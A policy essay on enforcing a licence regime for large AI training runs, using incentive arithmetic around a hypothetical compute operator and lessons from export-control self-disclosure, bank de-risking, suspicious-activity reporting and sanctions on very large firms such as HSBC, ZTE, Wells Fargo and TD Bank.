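White Deer, a private equity firm, bought a Texas company called Unicat and then discovered that it had been selling to Iran and other sanctioned countries. White Deer disclosed the sales and in 2025 escaped prosecution, while Unicat received a non-prosecution agreement and paid penalties. Treating buyers separately from the companies they buy would also be useful in computing, where large operators often acquire small ones. Otherwise, a hyperscaler that found an old unlicensed run in a newly bought company's logs would have a strong incentive to delete the logs.

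### Would Harrow disclose?

Suppose the penalty is F if the authority catches a company that kept quiet, the chance of being caught is q, and disclosure earns a discount d. A company that counts only money discloses if the certain cost is below the expected one:

(1 − d) × F < q × F, which means q > 1 − d

With a 50% discount, disclosing a violation lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of being caught is above one half. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so raising it, as Congressman Self's bill would, makes violations less attractive but doesn't make disclosure more attractive.

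Treating silence as an aggravating factor does change the result. If it multiplies the penalty by k, the condition becomes:

q > (1 − d) ÷ k

Raising the penalty for silence by half (k = 1.5) lowers the critical chance to one in three, and doubling it lowers the chance to one in four. On the BIS grid, the base doubles when silence turns a careless violation into an egregious one, but a penalty already at the statutory maximum cannot be increased.

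Now suppose that a week after Pell's contract ends, with the run already over, a routine audit at Harrow links the three accounts and finds no licence. At the top of the grid's ranges, disclosure costs Harrow $144 million. With a one in ten chance of being caught, silence costs $28.8 million on average, or $57.6 million if BIS would treat the case as egregious, so Harrow would keep quiet.

Its lawyers might think the chance is higher, because the audit itself has created witnesses. If ten people know the result and each independently has a 3% chance of telling the authority, the chance that at least one does is:

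1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%

That is just enough to make disclosure worthwhile if staying silent doubles the penalty. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers may therefore encourage self-disclosure as much as a bigger discount would. Extreme Networks learned of its problem from a whistleblower, and the journalist who called six months later evidently had a source too.

BIS penalises silence about a violation that a company "has identified", so a company can avoid this factor by never looking. With a one in ten chance of being caught, Harrow's cheapest choice is to skip the audit, which carries an expected penalty of $28.8 million. The expected penalty is $57.6 million if it audits and keeps quiet, and it faces a certain $144 million if it audits and discloses. BIS can reduce the incentive to skip audits by treating a poor compliance programme as an aggravating factor, but a licensing law could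 address it more directly by requiring operators to compare large accounts at fixed intervals and penalising a missed comparison whether or not an unlicensed run took place.

### Reporting a run that can still be stopped

BIS gives the same base discount whether a company reports one day into a violation or four years after it began, as Bosch did. Stopping immediately is only a mitigating factor. This is tolerable in export control, where the goods have usually left by the time anyone notices. But in Pell's training run, a report on day 70 is far more useful than one on day 107. The run would not pass 10^26 operations until about day 90, so if Harrow switches it off on day 70, the model will have received about 78% of that amount. Pell could still take a saved copy to another operator and finish training there, so Harrow must tell the regulator as well as cut Pell off. Once the run is over,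 a report only helps the authorities look for a finished model that Pell may already have copied.

By day 70 Harrow has earned $35 million of its $50 million profit. Reporting means stopping, which also costs it the remaining $15 million. The table compares its choices, again assuming a one in ten chance of being caught.

| What Harrow does on day 70 | Profit it keeps | Expected penalty | Net result |
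| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps quiet, and silence does not raise the penalty | $50 million | $28.8 million | +$21.2 million |
| Keeps quiet, and silence doubles the penalty | $50 million | $57.6 million | −$7.6 million |
| Reports, and pays half the rent received so far | $35 million | $100.8 million | −$65.8 million |
| Reports, pays no penalty and keeps its profit | $35 million | None | +$35 million |
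| Reports, pays no penalty but hands over its profit | None | None | Zero |

A 50% discount is clearly not enough here. Full immunity works, but if Harrow also kept its profit, it could make a business of hosting doubtful customers and reporting them just before the threshold. Making it hand over the profit removes that option. Harrow then does better by reporting than by staying silent only if silence doubles the penalty, so the two rules have to be adopted together.

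A sensible schedule would therefore exempt a careless operator from fines, but still take its profit from the run, if it stops the run and reports it within a day or so of discovering it. The discount on fines could fall to perhaps 75% once the run has passed the threshold and 50% after it has finished. The clock should start when staff first identify the run. Otherwise, an operator could find it on day 20 and wait until day 89 to report it. An operator that knew from the beginning should get no immunity, no matter when it reports.

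### Does credit for disclosure work?

It is hard to tell from export control whether credit for self-disclosure leads companies to report more violations, because nobody can count the ones that go unreported. Declinations, or decisions not to prosecute, have been rare. Corporate Compliance Insights describes one for a NASA contractor in 2025 as only the second under the National Security Division's policy. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, called Bosch's settlement "an example of the benefits of voluntary self-disclosure", but his praise for his own agency's programme is not evidence that it changes companies' behaviour.

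Price-fixing cases provide better evidence. Since 1993 the Justice Department has offered immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) examined 20 years of US cases and estimated that the policy raised the rate at which the authorities detected cartels by 62% and cut the rate at which new ones formed by 59%. These estimates depend on a model of how cartels behave, because undetected cartels can't be observed either. They also reflect a race to confess, since each member knows that another may confess first and leave it with the full penalty. Harrow, by contrast, might be the only company that knows about Pell. The comparison fits better when a landlord, a lessor and a reseller all have a share in the same training run. A regime could encourage them to race by giving full credit only to the first to report.

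Environmental law is a closer match for a lone operator. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a US programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own pollution violations. Facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which a discount does little unless the company thinks it might be caught.

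The main objection to credit for self-disclosure is that it lets companies buy leniency. Bosch supplied Huawei without a licence for four years, and no prosecutor charged it. Large companies can also earn the credit more easily. Extreme Networks produced nearly 400,000 documents, with translations, to secure its agreement. A small reseller could not afford to do that.

The first complaint is weaker than it looks. Bosch's penalty was more than three times the profit that the Justice Department identified, so the violation was unprofitable even with the credit for disclosure. The agreements with Bosch and Extreme also leave prosecutors free to charge individuals. If Bosch had kept quiet, it would probably have faced no case at all, rather than a larger fine. The complaint about small firms is fairer, and a licensing regime could address it by requiring the first report to include only the customer's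 name, the machines involved, and confirmation that they are off. Harrow could supply this within an hour, and the regulator could request the documents later.

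## Bank de-risking and the incentive to refuse lawful customers

An operator that doubts a customer can refuse the order to avoid the trouble of investigating or reporting the customer. Banks have done this for more than a decade, often to customers who had broken no law, in a practice called de-risking. Under the US statutory definition, quoted by the law firm Davis Polk (2023), a bank de-risks when it ends, restricts or declines business with a customer or a whole category of customers "rather than manage the risk associated with that relationship".

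### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a customer wants to rent as many chips as Pell did, and would earn Harrow $20 million more than the next-best use of those machines. If Harrow counts only money, it accepts the customer only if:

m > p × q × F

Here m is the $20 million margin, p is the chance that the customer's run is unlicensed, q is the chance that the authority detects and punishes it, and F is the penalty. If q is 0.5 and F is $2 billion, each percentage point of p costs Harrow $10 million on average. Harrow therefore refuses any customer with more than a 2% chance of being unlicensed, even though 49 out of 50 customers at that threshold are lawful.

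This calculation does not include a lawful customer's losses. Lawmakers could make Harrow pay $20 million for each wrongful refusal, or give careful operators a defence that cuts their expected penalty by 90%.

| Rule | Calculation ($ million) | Highest risk that Harrow accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for hosting only | 20 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000) | 2% |
| Wrongful refusal also costs $20 million | (20 + 20) ÷ (0.5 × 2,000) | About 4% |
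| Defence cuts the penalty by nine tenths | 20 ÷ (0.5 × 200) | 20% |

The defence has a much larger effect because it reduces the largest number in the calculation. A smaller penalty would also help. If it were $576 million, the maximum Harrow faced under the export-control rules, the cut-off would be about 7%.

Whether a higher cut-off is better for society depends on how much damage unlicensed training does. Suppose a lawful run is worth $500 million to the developer and its users, while an unlicensed one does $10 billion of damage on average. If refusing a customer prevents its run, Harrow should refuse customers whose runs have more than a 4.8% chance of being unlicensed, so its 2% cut-off is too strict. If the average damage is $100 billion, it should refuse those above 0.5%, and 2% is too lenient. People who disagree about the danger of unlicensed training will therefore disagree about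 which customers Harrow should refuse.

Harrow could also charge risky customers more. At a risk of 5% the expected penalty is $50 million, so Harrow would need another $30 million, about 10% of Pell's rent. A well-funded developer might pay that, but others would have to go without the compute.

### Fifty false alarms for five true ones

Harrow does not know p and has to estimate it from imperfect checks. Suppose the world's operators have a total of 1,000 large customers, five of which plan unlicensed runs. The operators screen them all with a test that is right 95% of the time, like the workload classifier considered earlier. The test flags nearly all of the five, but also about 50 lawful customers, so a flagged customer has only about a 9% chance of planning an unlicensed run.

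Without the test, the average risk is 0.5%, so operators with Harrow's figures would accept all 1,000 customers. With it, they refuse all 55 customers it flags, although 50 of them are lawful. A $20 million charge for wrongful refusal would not change this, because it raises the cut-off only to 4%, and about 9% of the flagged customers are unlicensed. The charge would have to be about $74 million for operators to accept the lawful ones. Under the diligence defence, an operator with a cut-off of 20% would accept everyone the test flagged, including the unlicensed developers.

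Investigating the flagged customers would work much better than either. If the investigation is also right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the test's, it clears about 47 of the 50 lawful customers and leaves two or three under suspicion with the unlicensed ones. Cleared customers then have a 0.5% chance of being unlicensed and the rest have a 64% chance, so the operator would make the same decisions with a cut-off of 2%, 4% or 20%. This is a further reason for the law to make operators investigate flagged customers.

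In practice, the errors would probably overlap, because an honest company with an obscure ownership structure may look suspicious both times. But an imperfect investigation can still be worthwhile. On these figures, an operator could spend up to about $13 million investigating each flagged customer and still be better off. A bank cannot spend nearly that much on a corner shop's account, so closing the account may be cheaper than checking whether the shop is honest.

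### The fines and the retreat of correspondent banks

Between 2012 and 2014, US authorities imposed very large penalties on international banks, including HSBC in 2012. The largest was against the French bank BNP Paribas, which pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiring to evade US sanctions. According to the Justice Department, the court ordered the bank to forfeit $8.8336 billion, pay a $140 million fine and serve five years' probation.

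Naharnet's *U.S. Orders BNP Paribas to Pay $8.9 bn in Sanctions Case* reports that most of the penalty reflected the value of the illegal transactions: $6.4 billion for Sudan, $1.7 billion for Cuba and $650 million for Iran. A bank normally keeps only a small fee for moving money. If the fee were 0.1% (an invented figure) and the bank had a 50% chance of being caught and forfeiting the full amount of an illegal payment, it would expect to lose money on any payment with more than a 0.2% chance of being illegal. An honest bank had less to fear than this suggests, because BNP had joined a conspiracy, but a penalty of nearly $9 billion still gave compliance officers good reason to be cautious.

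Banks became less willing to serve other banks abroad. A bank in a small country often cannot make dollar payments itself, so it keeps an account with a larger foreign bank, its correspondent. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) counts these relationships using records from SWIFT, the network that carries most international payment messages. The number of relationships fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. The number of country pairs with a direct link fell from 10,800 to 9,800. *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, reports that the loss had reached about 25% by 2020.

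Rice and von Peter compared countries and found that those with a long record of weak money-laundering controls lost at least 20 percentage points more of their correspondent banks. More corrupt countries also lost more, while growing economies lost fewer. Some of the withdrawal was therefore what regulators wanted. Bank mergers did not explain the fall. But the figures are for whole countries, so they cannot show whether a careful bank in a badly governed country kept its correspondent.

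Complete loss of access was rare. Rice and von Peter estimated from data on deposits between banks that 14% of country pairs had a direct link in 2018, and that another 74% could send money through one other country. Eight destinations could not receive payments through this network. Compute has no close equivalent of these indirect routes. If Harrow refuses a developer and the developer then rents through a reseller, Harrow may host the same run while knowing less about it.

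### What happened to the customers

Exporters lost business when their banks lost correspondents. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) combines confidential data on severed correspondent relationships with export data for individual firms in emerging Europe. In the forthcoming journal version, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues report that exports fell significantly at firms, especially small and medium-sized ones, whose banks had lost access to correspondent banking. These firms replaced only part of the lost sales at home, so their revenue and employment fell, and some other firms closed. Exports also fell at the country level, which means domestic competitors did not simply take over the business.

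One rival explanation is that weak banks lose their correspondents and also tend to have weak customers. *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe* helps to rule this out because it relies on an unexpected change by the US regulator, which individual exporters in the region did not cause. The study is the best evidence here that pressure on an intermediary can harm customers who have done nothing wrong.

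The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, surveyed 406 banks, including 115 near the Mexican border, for its report *Bank Secrecy Act*. It also analysed reports of suspicious activity and modelled the causes of branch closures. GAO's *Banking at the Border* (2018) estimates that 80% of the border banks had terminated accounts because of the risk of breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. An estimated 80% also limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers attracted extra attention from regulators. RegReport (2018) gives the margin of error as 11 percentage points either way.

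These are percentages of banks, not customers. A bank counts even if it closed only a few accounts, and some of the closed accounts may have belonged to criminals. Small businesses that handle a lot of cash were among the customers that most often lost their accounts, and such businesses are useful to money launderers. Banks also closed branches for ordinary reasons. Nationally, they were more likely to close branches in urban, younger and richer counties, though GAO thought money-laundering risk mattered relatively more near the border.

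Migrants who send money home depend on money-transfer companies, which need bank accounts. GAO told Congress that some of these companies were losing access to banks, and drew on case studies of four fragile countries. Companies without accounts may use channels outside the banking system, which are generally less transparent and easier for money launderers and terrorists to exploit.

The effect on prices is less clear. Rice and von Peter found that sending money became cheaper in most countries despite the loss of correspondents, but costs generally fell less where more correspondents left. Every country where costs rose had lost correspondents, but this is weak evidence because nearly all countries had lost some.

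Charities that work in war zones have similar difficulties. The Charity & Security Network (2017), which campaigns on their behalf, found that two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad had problems with financial services. According to Thomson Reuters, the most common problems were delayed transfers and higher fees, and account closures were less common. Banks gave some charities 30 days to move their money without explaining why, so the charities could not correct a misunderstanding.

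Broad surveys of banking problems can exaggerate de-risking. Civil Society's *Over 90% of charities experienced banking issues in past two years* (2024) reports a British survey in which 92% of 1,907 respondents had at least one problem. Three-quarters named changing the people authorised to sign for an account as their main difficulty, which is mostly due to poor administration rather than a bank's fear of penalties.

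### Low profit or fear of penalties?

Banks often say they drop customers because the accounts make too little money. In a 2017 survey cited by Rice and von Peter, about 40% of banks gave a change in business strategy as a reason for ending correspondent relationships. About a third cited low profit or the cost of the necessary checks, and 22% cited compliance or reputation. The US Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) also describes profitability as the primary factor in de-risking in general.

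This is less of a rival explanation than it appears, because the Treasury's idea of profitability includes the cost of compliance as well as expected revenue, as Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* notes. In the formula for refusal, a customer becomes unattractive if m falls or if p × q × F rises. Bankers near the Mexican border described both problems in Radical Compliance's *Report Flags ‘Derisking Risk’ in Banking Sector* (2018). They called some customers "very high risk for the bank with very little reward", and several said that recent enforcement had made them more cautious.

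To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare equally profitable customers under different penalties, which most de-risking research cannot do. Consumer Finance Monitor criticizes the Treasury's work on similar grounds in *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation*. The study of exporters comes closest because a regulator's unexpected change led to the lost relationships, but it measures the harm to customers better than it measures the banks' motives.

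The distinction matters to lawmakers mainly when they choose a remedy. If operators refuse lawful customers because checking them costs too much, lawmakers can make the checks cheaper, for example by giving operators a public licence register. If operators fear being punished despite honest checks, cheaper checks will not reassure them, and the law needs to limit the penalty.

### Crying wolf

A bank that fears a fine can also protect itself by reporting its customers. The economist Előd Takáts showed how this can make reports useless in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006). In his model, a payment is money laundering with probability α. The bank pays to monitor it, receives a signal that is right with probability δ, and decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether there is a report, and chooses how hard to investigate. The bank is fined if the government proves that a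 payment it didn't report was laundering, but not if it reports an innocent customer.

Even a clean signal leaves some chance of laundering:

β₀ = α(1 − δ) ÷ (α + δ − 2αδ)

The base-rate example has α = 0.005 and δ = 0.95, so a customer that passes the test still has a 0.026% chance of being unlicensed. Suppose the law requires operators to report suspicious customers, and that Harrow again faces a $2 billion penalty and a 0.5 chance of detection. Not reporting this customer costs Harrow about $264,000 on average:

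0.00026 × 0.5 × $2 billion ≈ $264,000

If a report takes $50,000 of staff time, Harrow should report even the customers that passed. Once every operator does the same, the regulator has 1,000 reports and knows no more than it would with none. With enough staff for 50 investigations, it would probably find no unlicensed runs, whereas it would have found about four if operators had reported only the 55 flagged customers.

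Takáts proposes lower fines. In this example, once Harrow has paid for the test, any fine between about $1.1 million and $380 million makes it report only the flagged customers. He also proposes a fee for each report. A fee of $250,000 would raise Harrow's cost per report to $300,000, just enough to stop it from reporting customers that passed. Harrow would still report flagged ones, because staying silent about them costs $87 million on average. A regulator could refund the fee when a report proved correct, so that a small operator would not hesitate to report a real case.

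More surprisingly, Takáts concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, which already gives banks more reason to report, so also raising the fine would produce too many reports. This departs from Becker's argument for heavy penalties because Takáts treats banks as honest informants rather than criminals. That assumption suits an independent operator like Harrow better than one that owns part of its customer. A licensing law could therefore set a moderate fine for carelessly failing to report and keep the heaviest penalties for operators that knowingly host unlicensed runs.

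The evidence for "crying wolf" is mixed. Takáts notes that US fines and reports both rose in the decade before he wrote, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. Estimates of the amount laundered were stable, and regulators complained of "defensive filing". This fits the model, but prosecutors may also have moved to other work after the September 2001 attacks. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that reports increased and their quality declined in most countries, though not in the Netherlands.

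More reports can also mean more crime. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that US banks under pressure to make profits adopt lax reporting policies, which attract criminal customers and increase suspicious activity. Counties with more competition and less profitable banks had more reports. If this is right, a regulator that cuts fines in response to a surge in reports may be rewarding the banks that caused it.

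*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections with banks that inspectors had not visited. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The study examined inspections, not the size of fines, so it does not refute Takáts. But it suggests that a compute regulator would do better to visit operators regularly than to threaten them with very large penalties.

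### Rules for regulators and rules for banks

The Treasury's 2023 strategy aims to reduce de-risking partly by making banks' duties clearer. The strategy recommends that the government consider revising the Bank Secrecy Act's regulations and guidance, according to ICBA's *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023). GAO had already called for a review of how those regulations affect banks' willingness to serve customers. Clearer rules should help customers whom banks refuse out of uncertainty about the law, but they do little for customers whose accounts would lose money even if the law were clear.

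Since 2025 the Trump administration has focused instead on banks that refuse customers for political or reputational reasons. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since June, bars two federal regulators from criticising or penalising a bank over "reputation risk", or encouraging it to drop a customer because of political views or lawful but unpopular business. The rule does not bind banks, and the regulators can still supervise banks' controls on illicit finance, so the penalty for serving a money launderer is unchanged.

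One of the two regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also investigated nine large banks. Banking Dive reports that the law professor Adam Levitin called its preliminary findings of December 2025 a "nothing burger" because they showed extra scrutiny of some industries but no denials of service. The full report in October 2026 did describe denials. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that PNC refused credit to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners, and that Capital One turned away both abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights group. The OCC had reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints but could not determine how common such cases were.

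The OCC accepted that money-laundering rules can justify refusing a customer, but warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". The danger would be greater in computing, where a cloud company with a stake in AI development could refuse a competitor's order and blame the licensing law. A regulator could check for this by comparing an operator's refusal rate for rivals with its rate for similar customers that do not compete with it.

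Penalising banks for wrongly refusing customers, as well as for wrongly accepting them, would balance the incentives but could leave banks with no safe choice. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised action against discriminatory account closures, though Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that this may exceed its authority. A compute operator should be penalised for refusing a customer only if it could tell in advance that refusal was wrong, such as when the regulator has confirmed the customer's licence and the operator has no other evidence against the customer.

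### A right to service, with reasons and an appeal

The European Union's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives any consumer legally resident in the EU the right to open a basic payment account. A bank must decide within ten business days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must normally give its reasons in writing and explain how to complain. The bank must refuse if opening the account would break anti-money-laundering law, and it can withhold its reasons if disclosing them would undermine that law or national security.

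The directive does not cover companies, but French law does. A company in France that has no account and cannot get one can ask the central bank to designate a bank that must provide basic services. A compute regulator could similarly designate an operator for a licensed developer whom others had refused. This would be harder than with banks, because a bank can open another account cheaply, but an operator that gives one customer 60,000 chips cannot rent them to anyone else. It would be more practical to require operators to consider every licensed customer on the same terms, and to designate an operator only when it has spare machines.

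Requiring operators to give reasons for a refusal would cost much less. If Harrow told a start-up that its owner's name matched one on a sanctions list, the start-up could quickly prove that the owner was a different person. Sometimes Harrow could not give its reasons without warning a suspect. US banks have this problem because the law forbids them to tell a customer that they have reported it to the government. In such cases, an independent reviewer could see the full file and decide whether the refusal was justified. The review would have to take days rather than months, or the start-up would lose its place in the queue for chips.

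A comfort letter instead reassures the service provider. In it, an authority states that it does not object to a particular customer or transaction. US sanctions officials have issued such letters to banks for humanitarian payments. The letters are useful for unusual cases but too slow for thousands of ordinary ones, and they may not bind every authority that could later prosecute.

Licensing would make comfort letters much easier to provide. Confirmation of a customer's licence number from the regulator's register could itself protect the operator, unless the operator knew that the licence did not cover the training run. Harrow would then have little reason to refuse a licensed customer.

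That would not cover customers who do not need a licence. A company that rents 60,000 chips to run a finished model, or trains just below the threshold, has no licence number for Harrow to look up. The regulator could give such a customer a letter confirming that it needs no licence as long as it uses the chips as described. If the description was false, the customer would be liable. The operator would also be liable, but only if it knew the description was false or had ignored later warning signs.

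### Who would lose access to computing first

Nobody has measured how a training-licence law would affect which customers operators accept. Banks' experience and operators' financial incentives both suggest that operators would be most likely to refuse lawful customers who bring in little profit, are expensive to check, or have records that resemble an offender's.

Start-ups seem the most likely to be refused. They have no history with the operator, their ownership may change with each round of investment, and they sometimes need a lot of computing power before they have much revenue. When chips are scarce, Harrow can also replace them easily. If another customer is waiting and the start-up would add only $5 million to Harrow's profit, the cut-off falls from 2% to 0.5%, a level of risk that an ordinary customer in the base-rate example already carries.

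Universities should be fairly safe if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, because 1,000 H100s would need more than nine years to reach it. But dozens of laboratories may rent chips through accounts that share one billing address, which was among the warning signs in Pell's case. An operator that relied on automatic alerts might suspend them all and take weeks to sort out the mistake. At the 10^24 FLOP threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, many more academic projects would need individual checks, and those projects would bring in little profit to pay for the checks.

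Operators would probably treat customers from certain countries worse than their conduct deserved. A company in Malaysia or Indonesia might have transparent owners and a valid licence, yet an operator could still reject it because US officials associate those countries with smuggled chips. Correspondent banks set a discouraging precedent when they withdrew from countries with weak controls. A treaty could help by requiring operators to accept a licence from any member country unless they had evidence against the customer. Operators would accept this rule more readily if it also protected them when a foreign regulator had issued the licence by mistake.

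## TD Bank, Wells Fargo and ZTE: sanctions on firms too large to close

The smallest operators may refuse customers out of fear, but a hyperscaler may doubt that an authority would ever use its heaviest penalty. Suppose Harrow also ran hospital records, bank payments and government email. Withdrawing its operating permit would hurt millions of people who had nothing to do with Pell, and Harrow's directors would know it. US banking regulators have faced the same problem since 1992, when Congress gave them the power to close a bank convicted of money laundering.

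### A power that regulators have not used

After the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a global bank that had allegedly served Saddam Hussein and the Medellín drug cartel, Congress created a procedure for ending the charters of banks convicted of money laundering. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*, if a national bank is convicted of either of the two main money-laundering offences, the OCC must notify the bank that it intends to end the bank's charter, and must schedule a hearing. If the bank is convicted of breaking the reporting rules, the OCC can choose whether to do so. State-chartered banks face a parallel procedure that can end their deposit insurance.

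The OCC must weigh five factors: what senior executives knew, whether the bank had procedures to prevent the offence, how fully it co-operated, what it has improved since, and whether the local community would lose adequate banking services. Rohit Chopra, then head of the US consumer finance agency, stressed that a bank's size or clout is not on the list (Chopra, in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*). Size can still matter indirectly, because a bank with a thousand branches can raise the fifth factor in every town it serves.

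By autumn 2024 regulators had never used the power, according to American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used*. Riggs Bank pleaded guilty to a reporting offence in 2005, but another bank had already agreed to buy it. U.S. Bancorp signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2018, so it was not convicted. According to Chopra, a bank can also get round the law by pleading guilty to *conspiring* to launder money, which is not one of the listed offences, or by having its holding company plead guilty, which leaves the bank's charter unaffected.

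In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy, including conspiracy to launder money, and its US holding company pleaded guilty to causing the reporting failures, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). *Director Chopra's Discussion Draft // Enforcement Manual Addendum* then proposed that the FDIC start proceedings after any conviction related to money laundering. American Banker's *Chopra calls on FDIC to step up AML enforcement after TD case* notes that this policy would have covered TD. It might also have pushed prosecutors towards agreements that involve no conviction.

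If an AI licensing law tied an operator's permit to a criminal conviction, prosecutors would probably avoid seeking that conviction in the same way. It would be better to let the authority open permit proceedings based on its own findings, with a range of possible outcomes. Prosecutors could then charge Harrow with what it did without also deciding whether it should stay in business.

### Arthur Andersen and HSBC

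Prosecutors had reason to worry that criminal charges could destroy a large firm. In March 2002 they charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about its client Enron. Clients had already begun to leave. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August because securities rules barred convicted felons from that work. Andersen had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then little of the firm remained.

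Prosecutors used deferred prosecution agreements much more often in the years after Arthur Andersen's collapse. It is doubtful that the collapse justified this. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. Prosecutors may have spared the most fragile companies, which would make convictions look safer than they are. Still, a conviction can destroy an audit firm more easily than most companies, because an audit firm sells little except its reputation and its right to sign accounts.

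If a cloud company lost its permit, somebody else could run its data centres. This happened on a small scale when UKCloud, a British company with many public-sector customers, went into liquidation in October 2022 and the Official Receiver kept its services going while customers moved elsewhere. No government has a tested plan for doing the same with a hyperscaler.

Fear of wider damage was explicit in HSBC's case. Between 2006 and 2010 the bank's US arm let through at least $881 million of drug money, and for most of that time it gave Mexico its lowest risk rating. HSBC had also hidden the names of sanctioned countries in payment messages. In December 2012 it agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money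 Laundering*. It accepted a monitor, replaced almost all its senior managers and took back bonuses from its most senior compliance officers. Prosecutors dropped the charges when the agreement expired in 2017.

The Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, concludes from internal Treasury records that Attorney General Eric Holder and other department leaders overruled the section because they feared serious consequences for the financial system. The report is partisan and the committee never officially adopted it, but Holder had told the Senate in March 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. He later backed away from the remark.

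Britain had also lobbied for HSBC. OCCRP's *United States* (2016) reports that the British finance minister, George Osborne, and the UK regulator contacted US officials and warned of "financial calamity". A treaty body that tried to close a hyperscaler should expect a similar warning from the company's home government. The warning might be true, and the treaty body would have to judge it within days using information that comes mostly from the company.

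### How ZTE closed and reopened

The United States did bring one very large company to a halt, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE, which had about 75,000 employees. In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally sending American technology to Iran. It agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which the government suspended $300 million. BIS also suspended a seven-year order denying ZTE American goods. ZTE promised to discipline the employees involved, but BIS later found that the company had paid nearly all of them full bonuses and lied about it, so BIS activated the order in April 2018.

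ZTE needed American chips for its equipment and Google's software for its phones. On 9 May 2018, less than four weeks after the BIS order cut it off from both, it announced that its main operations had ceased. Within days, President Trump said he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior management, and fund a compliance team, chosen by BIS, for ten years. The $1 billion payment is well above Seagate's penalty, which is BIS's largest outside the ZTE settlements. BIS lifted the order on 13 July. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018 and returned to profit the next year.

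The threat to ZTE was believable partly because most of the jobs at risk were in China. BIS used it to get much heavier terms than in the first settlement. But the order lasted only three months, and other companies could see that a president might lift such an order in exchange for something else.

A denial order would work differently against a cloud company. A manufacturer that cannot buy components stops producing almost at once, while a data centre full of chips can keep running for years, though repairs would be harder. A denial order would therefore stop Harrow from expanding, much as regulators stopped TD Bank and Wells Fargo from growing, but a training run like Pell's could continue.

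### Growth caps at Wells Fargo and TD Bank

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve prohibited Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its management. Employees had opened many accounts without customers' authorisation. The bank hired a new chief executive in 2019 and was spending about $2 billion a year on risk and controls by 2025, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs*. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after outside reviews and its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the order the following March (Federal Reserve, 2026).

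While Wells Fargo was under the cap, Bank of America and Citigroup grew by 44% and JPMorgan Chase by 76%, National Mortgage News reports. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, a *Risk Quantum* comparison of all the large US banks, gives a range of 18.5% to 141.8%. If Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 44%, the cap left it with about $860 billion less in assets. Assuming a 1% annual return on those assets, it was losing $8.6 billion of profit a year by the time the cap ended, compared with a little over $5 billion in penalties, settlements and redress since 2016. The bank might have grown more slowly anyway because of the scandal, but the cap was plausibly the heavier sanction.

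TD Bank received the second such cap. According to the IRS release, executives held the compliance budget flat for years, leaving 92% of transaction volume without automatic monitoring from 2018 to April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, and one of them gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards. TD agreed to pay the Justice Department $1.89 billion, after a 20% reduction for partial co-operation, and to accept a monitor for three years. Banking Dive puts total penalties from all authorities at $3.09 billion.

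The OCC capped the combined assets of TD's two US banks at their September 2024 level, about $434 billion. If the banks miss the deadlines for fixing their controls, the OCC can make them reduce their assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% each further year, according to a Treasury Department fact sheet. Three cuts of 7% would remove about a fifth of the banks' assets. TD also needs the OCC's approval to open a branch, and its US board must justify its spending on compliance before it pays a dividend. The cap does not apply to TD's Canadian operations or its securities business (TD Bank Group, 2024).

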